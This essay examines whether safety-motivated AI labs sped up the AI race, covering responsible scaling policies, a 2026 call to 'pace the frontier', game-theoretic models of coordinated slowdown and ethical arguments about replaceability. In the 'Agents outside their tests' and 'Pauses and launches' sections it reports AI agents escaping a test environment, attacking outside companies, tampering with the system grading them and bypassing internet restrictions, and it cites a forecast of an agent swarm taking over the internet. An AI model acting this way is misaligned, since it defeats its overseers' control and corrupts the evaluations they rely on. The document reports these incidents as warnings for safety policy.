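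### What other labs copied

Amodei expects Anthropic to improve other labs by example, and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best test of this. Anthropic published it on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies defined dangerous abilities in advance and tied stronger protections to them. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two, which adopted similar frameworks "within a few months".

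OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic's. Three months is short enough to suggest that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, though OpenAI was also under pressure from the British government, which had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. DeepMind published its framework days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also promoted the idea. It is hard to say whether Anthropic's finished example or the governments' deadlines mattered more, but similar frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic, perhaps later and with less detail.

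Lawmakers then took up the idea. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This may be Anthropic's most lasting influence, because a company cannot drop a legal duty when competition gets harder. But while the California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, it lets developers choose most of the thresholds and protections and does not require the framework to include a promise to pause.

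Other companies have also copied some of the work behind the policy. Anthropic says several now use filters similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. Outside researchers could have designed such filters, but only a company with a widely used model can test them against thousands of determined users. This is decent evidence that companies building frontier models can make AI safer in ways outsiders cannot.

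The promise to pause spread less well. OpenAI loosened its commitment in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic was therefore following at least one competitor when it made its pledge depend on what others did ten months later. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

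It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's retreat caused other labs to retreat further. But it made doing so easier to defend, because a company is unlikely to face criticism for lacking a promise that the most safety-minded lab considers impractical. A lab's example can therefore lead others to weaken their promises as well as strengthen them.

Amodei still thinks that when recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, they help spread good practices. In a passage Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Zvi finds this plausible but worries that candidates may just give the reasons they think Anthropic wants to hear. His stronger objection is that Anthropic encourages other labs to copy its speed as well as its practices, and that it could set the same example from second place.

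### ChatGPT and the pace of the race

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the clearest case of a safety-minded lab speeding up the race. OpenAI built it on an older model, GPT-3.5, while still preparing GPT-4. Rumours about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, which The Atlantic reported, may explain why OpenAI hurried.

If the rumour did prompt the launch, Anthropic's existence might have brought the boom forward by only about three and a half months, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and would probably have offered it as a chatbot anyway. This is a guess, and it doesn't account for any checks that OpenAI skipped to launch early.

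OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google, but its release of ChatGPT gave Google a reason to be less careful. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which its managers had thought too risky to release. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, they declared a "code red". In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to review new AI products faster and accept more risk in releasing them. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and in April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to move faster.

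Google might have lost patience even without ChatGPT. Character.AI, which two former Google researchers had started, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Meta was releasing chatbots too. Someone would probably have made a popular chatbot within a year or two, but it might have been a weaker company that frightened Google less.

The labs founded over safety have also stayed in the lead. A 2026 table from the research institute Epoch AI attributes every record-setting model since GPT-4 to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none to Meta, DeepSeek or xAI. This counts against the claim that careful labs must hurry because careless ones would otherwise lead, since the careful labs have mostly been competing with each other for more than three years.

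The founders can answer that their competitors are close behind. Amodei estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by six to twelve months. If the three leading developers had all stopped in the middle of 2026, a Chinese lab could have caught up within about a year. If only Anthropic had stopped, OpenAI and Google would have carried on, and advanced AI would hardly have been delayed.

But those estimates assume the three leaders kept building. Chinese labs and Meta have learned from the leaders' published research, hired people they trained, and raised money because ChatGPT showed how much a chatbot could earn. Without the leaders, the followers would have started later and known less, so today's gap of six to twelve months probably understates how much time the world lost.

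Google would very likely have built powerful AI even if Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all chosen other careers. In 2017 its researchers, working in a team separate from DeepMind, invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But Google did not release its chatbot until competition from OpenAI pushed it to. Its history therefore supports both the founders' belief that advanced AI was coming and their critics' belief that it could have come more slowly. Which belief is right depends on how long Google's managers would have kept waiting without that pressure, and OpenAI acted before they had to decide.

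## The founders call for a slower race, 2026

Until 2026 the founders mostly treated the pace of AI as something they could not control. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei called progress "inexorable" and compared it to a bus that people can steer but not stop. In January 2026 he still doubted that one company's restraint would slow it much. Anthropic began to qualify this view in June, when it proposed "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading labs would have to join and have a credible way to show that they had. Three months later Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

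### Agents outside their tests

That summer several labs disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had reached outside systems without permission. The largest case was at OpenAI, which in July was testing how well about 1,200 agents could exploit software flaws. About 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents escaped from their closed environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the agents hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that they were trying to score higher on the test.

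Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. But OpenAI had not meant to let the agents out, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

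On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when labs in one country, or everywhere, develop AI above a specified level of capability. A government could do that only if it could measure what labs had built internally.

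OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures a few days later, including Ilya Sutskever's. NVIDIA had announced its deal to expand his company's computing power only the day before. It is consistent to want a slowdown that binds every lab and to keep speeding up until there is one, and most of the founders did so for the rest of the year.

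### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio objects that he never explains how he arrived at this forecast. The omission is a real weakness, because his case for acting immediately depends heavily on the forecast.

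He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him. Some banks already have government supervisors working among their staff in this way. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, both during training and before release. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

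Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators see how it was building AI. It made an agreed slowdown depend on its competitors and on governments, much as it had done in February when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei thought regulation would work best because it would bind companies that refused to cooperate. Since laws take time, he wanted the labs to start setting standards voluntarily.

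Amodei presents the founding of Anthropic and the call to slow down as parts of one strategy. He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic looked for a middle way. In his November sequel, he admits that although a leading company can do more to pull competitors towards better practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

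He therefore still claims that nobody can stop AI, but no longer that nobody can slow it much. He says he did not ask for a slowdown earlier because a pause in 2023 "made little sense" when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

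This is a good answer about alignment research, but other preparations did not need powerful models. Congress could have debated an antitrust exemption in 2023, and the labs could have given outside evaluators access and learned how to verify each other's promises. If they had, the three steps might have been ready when the agents escaped.

### The other founders' answers

Altman wrote that he agreed, and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. He promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk posted "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI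 had never released.

Hassabis also endorsed a variation of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). He had originally intended DeepMind to slow down near the end, and an agreement among the leaders would let him try this without a single dominant lab.

Mark Zuckerberg, who did not start Meta's AI work because of safety concerns, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a coordinated slowdown. He said that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His reply shows why Amodei preferred regulation to a voluntary agreement, which would leave Meta free to catch up if it did not join.

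Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two countries did agree later that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

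### Pauses and launches

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei wrote. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, and suspended work on its next model, Astra. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

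OpenAI did much more than talk about restraint, since shelving a flagship model is expensive. But the company usually stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas Amodei wanted labs to slow down enough to prevent such failures.

Anthropic's pauses were more limited. In August it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 22 September, ten days after the essay, it released Claude Opus 5.5. In November it announced a training delay of at least six weeks. Gaining one year would take nearly nine six-week delays.

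None of this strictly contradicts the essay, in which Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But outsiders cannot tell from a launch date whether a company is pacing itself, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

The timing also invited suspicion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic had filed a draft for a share offering in early June, days before it released Claude Fable 5. By the end of November it had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He did not think Anthropic's chief executive should decide the pace.

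### The charge of forming a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. Courts could treat a joint promise to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies resisted the idea, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused the labs of trying to form a cartel.

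The critics argue plausibly that Anthropic would benefit. If everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Large companies can also afford audits more easily. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, more than most start-ups could afford. The same article notes that METR, the evaluator Amodei named in September, receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

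Congress could remove much of this advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models and letting a public agency choose the evaluators. Amodei moved some way towards this in November, when he outlined legislation under which government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company that wanted rules only for its competitors would take a risk by giving the state these powers over its own laboratory.

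By December the labs had agreed to much less than this. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but companies that break it face no legal penalty. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, who had begun work at Anthropic by November. Auditors can reveal how fast a company is developing AI, but none of these measures limits that speed.

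Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's sequel but thought it did not go nearly far enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China. He thinks it would therefore probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. He and Amodei mainly disagree about how close researchers are to knowing how to align a superintelligence.

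### When two competitors can both slow down

Amodei's plan assumes that competing labs can hold back together. Twelve days after his essay came out, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which analyses when two firms that care only about profit would hold back together without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is some risk, which generally grows with the firm's distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

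If g is 0.5 and a firm races for a year from the threshold, the firm ends up half a unit above the threshold. It must then pause for a year for safety to catch up. The risk continues during the pause because the firm still has the dangerous system.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

where α measures how much the firm gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh study a "pacing" strategy for firms that are tied:

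- Below the threshold, both race, because there is no danger.
- On the threshold, both advance at speed g, keeping level with safety.
- Somewhat above it, both pause until safety catches up.
- Far above it, both race, because the wait would be so long that it cost them more in lost growth than it saved in risk.

If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it.

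Whether firms will follow this strategy depends on the danger. In the simplest case the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike, is the same number λ everywhere above the threshold. There are then three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so permanent pacing cannot last.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race.
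- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even when its rival keeps racing.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The outlook is better between the limits, where both firms prefer pacing and each only needs to trust the other to pace. In the low-risk case they race even if a disaster would be terrible for everyone else, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace, which would include labs whose founders are sincere about safety.

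Firms find it harder to trust each other when they can hide their progress. A firm that races in secret for a time L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. With the hazard of 0.75 and discount rate of 3 used above, pacing holds only if L is no more than about 0.27 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Amodei's first step does not slow any firm by itself, but in this model it can make the second step possible.

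The real situation is harder, because there are at least three leading American labs and several Chinese ones, and there is no agreement about where the safety threshold is. The model also leaves out the founders' main reason for being at the frontier, because its firms cannot raise g through their own research. It does imply that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so a lab that speeds up safety research helps make a slowdown possible.

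### Standing to ask, or responsibility for the race

Anthropic's founders had said that a careful lab at the frontier would have influence that outsiders lacked. The events of September partly support this. No large lab paused after the open letter of 2023, but when Amodei wrote, the heads of three competing labs expressed support within hours, and OpenAI matched his promise on evaluators. He could offer access to one of the world's strongest labs, and he knew from the inside that AI was speeding up its own development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that would always have raced can begin to cooperate if the danger rises enough. This suggests how a founder could consistently have thought an agreement hopeless in 2023 and possible in 2026.

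Critics answer that the founders are asking others to fix a problem the founders made. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes the accusation in its title. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by Amodei's own account recursive self-improvement had started at Anthropic too. Both companies began as attempts to make AI safer, and Alberto judges that they dominate progress at the frontier. With fewer strong competitors, an agreement might have been easier to reach and the danger might have arrived later.

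One way to test these views is to watch how competitors respond when a lab holds back. If OpenAI and Google space out their training runs after Anthropic delays one, Anthropic can slow the race, but it had probably also been speeding it up. If they carry on as before, Anthropic's founders were right that the company made little difference to the pace, but its example will not slow anyone down. The founders' case is strongest if competitors copy Anthropic's caution without responding to its speed, but Amodei has already conceded that everyone speeds up when the leading labs move fast.

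Anthropic's motives would become clearer if pacing made it lose its lead. It could lengthen a delay after a competitor had overtaken it, or support a law under which someone else chose and paid its evaluators. The embedded evaluators could also publish each lab's planned and actual start dates for training runs, so that outsiders could see how long the promises had delayed training.

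## What the repeated splits imply about the argument

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) all thought the world needed another lab, even though some existing labs had started with the same worries. Critics treat this pattern as evidence against the founding argument, but how strong that evidence is depends on what they infer from it.

### Predicting the next failure

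If each group of founders thought the last careful lab had failed, the next careful lab will probably fail too. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for predictions of this kind. Suppose something has happened s times in n cases, and that beforehand every possible underlying rate seemed equally likely. The chance that it happens in the next case is then

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no cases at all, the rule gives 1/2. With four failures in four cases it gives 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

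The four cases are limited evidence because most of the criticism was directed at only two labs. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of the next three labs had all come from OpenAI. Sutskever also expressed confidence in OpenAI when he left, so critics have to infer his distrust from his decision to start a competitor.

The count was also almost bound to come out this way, because people who are satisfied with a careful lab stay there or apply for a job instead of founding a rival. Asking only the founders of new labs therefore leaves out the people who thought the existing ones were adequate.

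The result also depends on what "failed" means.

| Meaning of "failed" | Failures so far | Laplace's estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of a new lab thought the existing ones inadequate | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| The same, counting each distrusted lab once | 2 of 2 (DeepMind, OpenAI) | 75% |
| The lab lost or weakened a founding safeguard | 3 of 4 (all but SSI, leaving out xAI, which had no rule to weaken) | 67% |
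| The lab scored below Meta in the 2026 AI Safety Index | 1 of 4 (xAI; SSI has no score) | 33% |

The last meaning is closest to the founders' claim to be more careful than others. Most of their labs have met that standard so far, though the index cannot measure how much they sped up the AI race.

Laplace's rule also doesn't account for why the labs disappointed people, which is more informative than how many did. A lab run by somebody else may escape OpenAI's problem if that problem was Sam Altman, but every later lab will have it too if it was the cost of computing.

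The founders' best reply is that they learned from their predecessors. OpenAI was set up without an owner because Google owned DeepMind. Anthropic's founders wanted leaders they could trust, and Sutskever avoided products because he had seen their effect on OpenAI. But each group mainly corrected the previous lab's most visible fault, and all of them still needed more computing power than they could pay for without outside investors. For anyone judging the next such lab, how it will pay for its computers is therefore a better first question than what its founders are like.

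### An argument anyone can use

Anthropic's founders justified leaving OpenAI with the argument that people who care about safety should build advanced AI themselves. Sutskever could later have used the same argument against Anthropic, because it sells products. So can anyone who believes they are more careful than the current leaders. If they all act on that belief, every serious disagreement about safety produces another competitor, and because of the unilateralist's curse, some of the new founders will likely have overestimated themselves.

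A natural objection is to ask what would happen if everybody did this. The philosopher Jonathan Glover considered it in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. It would be bad if all scientists worked on chemical weapons. But Glover cites David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include every fact that affects the consequences. The question then becomes what would happen if scientists took such jobs only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take them, and the answer is the same as for the single scientist.

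Some philosophers have tried to rescue the objection by leaving other people's behaviour out of the description of the act. Glover thinks this can lead to disaster. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did. Amodei likewise says that a careful lab that stops alone would only leave the field to others.

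Founders who really are more careful can be right to use this argument even if others have misused it, but they can act only on what they believe about themselves. Suppose ten groups are sure they would be more careful than the current leaders, and three of them are right. An outsider who knows only that a group is sure should give it a 30 per cent chance of being right. The group should start from about the same figure, unless it has evidence that the seven mistaken groups lack. Its confidence doesn't count as evidence, because all ten are confident.

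### What the founders gained

The argument's conclusion is also attractive to the people who make it. They may save the world by doing fascinating work, and some of them become extremely rich. In Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Bostrom asks Geoffrey Hinton why he does AI research if he expects governments to abuse it. Hinton says he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

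The researcher Katja Grace discussed motives like this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay on why people who feared AI so seldom tried to slow it. Working out how to create a mind is such a deep project that it can be hard to feel one shouldn't take part. Some people hope that AI will greatly extend human life and do not want to die just before it arrives. Others dislike being on the same side as opponents of technology, or find it unpleasant to obstruct other people's work. Grace based this list on conversations and her own impressions, so it cannot establish how common each motive is. Still, nearly all of these motives can be satisfied by starting a lab, and none by campaigning for a slowdown.

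The founders can answer that a motive does not make a claim false. Researchers who want a Nobel Prize still make real discoveries. They can also point out that Amodei gave up a secure position as a vice-president at OpenAI, and that Sutskever later refused to sell SSI to Meta.

These sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence than they first appear, because a famous researcher who leaves a large lab can usually raise money or find another good job. Daniel Kokotajlo took a greater risk when he refused OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, because he had no company of his own that stood to gain. Even a large sacrifice cannot show that a founder is right, since sincere people can be badly mistaken about how careful they will be. Self-interest does not refute the founding argument, but it is a good reason to give little weight to the founders' assurances that they are careful.

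### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if the founders were right that others would have built advanced AI, it is unclear whether this excuses them for helping to build it. Glover pointed out that, if it always worked, the excuse would also cover contract killers and torturers for the secret police. Somebody else is always willing to do these jobs, so the person who takes one could say that refusing would have saved nobody.

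Glover distinguishes people who say their action makes no difference from those who say it makes only a small one. He answers the second group with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. They later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, each of which holds 100 beans. No villager would notice losing one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small contributions add up to a real harm, each person is responsible for a share of it.

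The speed of AI development is a harm of this kind, if it is a harm at all. Suppose six labs together shorten the time available for safety research by three years. On Glover's principle, each lab is responsible for about six months of that loss, even though the others caused most of it.

The claim that someone else would have completely filled one's place is harder to answer. Glover responds by looking at side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work could do something useful instead, while his replacement might not have done anything useful otherwise. If he takes the job, his colleagues may think better of such work, and he will look like a hypocrite if he later campaigns against it. An obscure scientist's refusal might not matter much, but Glover notes that the refusal of someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. Several founders of AI labs were prominent in their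 field, which makes the excuse weaker for them than for most of their employees.

He also describes spirals, in which each person who acts makes others more likely to follow. When people sell a currency, its price falls, which persuades more people to sell. AI labs have followed a somewhat similar pattern. OpenAI's founders cited DeepMind as a reason to start their lab, and Musk later cited OpenAI as a reason to start his. A founder who says others will build AI anyway may partly be describing how others react to founders like him.

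If these side effects are too small to matter, Glover accepts the excuse. He rejects the principle he finds in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world but not through me. He thinks refusing to take part can be self-indulgent if other people suffer as a result. On his view, a founder who really did reduce the danger has done nothing wrong by taking part.

The course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) argue that refusing to do your part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. Many researchers have declined to found an AI lab because they thought it was too dangerous. Founders who go ahead benefit from that restraint, because they have fewer competitors for money and staff.

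In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner objects on different grounds. He considers an arms dealer who says that other dealers would have made the sale. Gardner answers that the dealer must still justify his own deals. He can cite other people's deals to justify them only if he sells arms in order to prevent those other deals, which ordinary arms dealers plainly do not do.

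Founders can pass this test if they built AI to keep it from careless people and their entry prevents something worse, but not if they would have built it anyway for money or scientific glory. Motives therefore matter more to this test than to whether the argument is true. Hassabis is a difficult case because he cared about safety but put scientific ambition first.

### Taking a job and creating one

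The philosopher William MacAskill offers the founders a better defence than the arms dealer's. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he argues that taking a job in a harmful industry can be right if you do less harm than whoever would otherwise have taken it. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

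This defence works better for someone who joins an AI lab than for someone who starts one. If an engineer turns down a job at an oil company, the company hires another engineer and produces about as much oil. If Anthropic's founders had not started Anthropic, there would have been no vacancy for a careless person to fill. Some of its investors' money would have gone to other labs, but probably not all of it. Schindler also helped by making his factories less productive, and a lab cannot do much of that and stay at the frontier.

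80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that MacAskill helped to found, later gave the idea less weight. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that people were using the idea to ignore the direct harm their work did. It adds that even if half of the effect would have happened anyway, half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. Skilled jobs also often stay empty when the best candidate refuses, and the next candidate may be much worse. This applies strongly to the people who scaled up language models at OpenAI, because by Amodei's own account very few people understood how important scale was.

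A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre makes a related criticism using the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Each trader was replaceable, yet together they caused a disaster. Everyone in the business could have given away all the money they ever made from it without undoing the damage. An ethical rule that excuses all of them clearly leaves something out, and so would a rule that excused every AI lab for a race the labs had created together.

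### Whether anybody had to build it

All these excuses assume that somebody else would have built advanced AI at about the same time. Grace doubts that technology is as hard to stop as that. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing half a million people a year. Scientists in many countries have largely avoided cloning people or editing the genes of embryos, even without a worldwide agreement. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. "People make real choices about technology", Grace concludes, and economic pressure is weaker than most people think.

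Her examples show that delays of decades are possible, but AI may be harder to delay than most of them. Cloning never earned companies billions of dollars a year, and no government thought it would lose a war without it. But training a frontier model requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than a biologist's laboratory. Regardless of these comparisons, Grace argues that a delay of five years could be very valuable, though people tend to reason that slowing AI is useless if nobody can stop it forever.

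Grace then asks whether a rival's project is a reason to start your own. In her simplest game, two players each have property worth 10 units and can build a weapon for 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's property. She adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. If that chance is p, your gains and losses are as follows.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
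| You build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

If p is 0, this is an ordinary arms race, and you should build regardless of what your rival does. If p is 1, you should never build. Grace works out the case in which p is 50 per cent. If your rival builds, you lose 6 units by building and 10 by holding back. If your rival holds back, you lose 1 unit by building and nothing by holding back, so you should do whatever your rival does. With her numbers, this is true whenever p is between 45 and 90 per cent.

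Grace admits that she made up the numbers, and the game leaves out the founders' main claim, that p would be lower if they did the building. But it shows why the belief that others will build anyway matters so much. Between those limits, that belief is the only reason to build, and a founder who acts on it gives the rival the same reason.

People who decide against founding a lab can also do safety work that helps the labs that do build AI. In another of Grace's models, you divide your effort between making AI more capable and making it safe, while your opponent ignores safety. Half of your safety work also helps your opponent. Putting all your effort into safety reduces your chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero, but with the numbers she chose it is still your best choice, because making your opponent's AI safer is worth more than winning.

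### The founders' strongest defence

The founders can concede many of these points and still argue that the world is better off with their labs. A lab that breaks promises falls short of its own standards, but the founding argument depends on how it compares with whoever would have led without it. If that leader would have made no promises, a lab that keeps half of its own may still be much safer.

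Grace reports a version of this defence from Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015. He suggested that appeals to slow down would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones would reach advanced AI first. Moral arguments against founding a lab have the same problem, because only people who worry about AI will listen to them. If all those people had stayed out, Google would still have had the transformer and Meta its computers, but fewer of the people in charge would have taken extinction seriously.

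Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe would be 40 per cent if AI were built by developers who were not worried about it. Suppose the founders' labs have lowered that to 30 per cent through their research and example, despite their mistakes, and that each extra year of preparation would have lowered it by 3 percentage points. The founders have then done more good than harm unless they brought advanced AI forward by more than three years and four months. Nobody knows the real figures, but someone who thinks other developers would have moved nearly as fast can reasonably believe imperfect labs have helped.

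This defence is stronger for the labs as a group than for any one of them. Once two or three careful labs are at the frontier, another one displaces fewer careless developers and may mostly compete with the careful ones. The founders of a sixth lab would therefore need a stronger case than OpenAI's founders did in 2015.

### What a future founder could show in advance

Most of the evidence about how careful the founders were appeared only after their labs had become powerful. A future founder could offer some of it beforehand, starting by giving control of the safeguard to a person or body that the lab does not choose or pay and cannot dismiss. That party also needs a power that survives a revolt by investors or staff, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. For example, the lab's contract with its computing supplier could require an independent evaluator's consent before any training run above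 a certain size starts.

The founder should also say exactly when the lab will stop. Grace suggests that labs agree on specific precautions for well-defined future situations, as biologists did at Asilomar. A useful condition might be that the lab stops training if two outside teams find that its agents escape from a standard test environment more than once in 1,000 attempts. Outsiders could check this themselves, whereas to apply OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause they would have needed to know OpenAI's opinion of its competitors.

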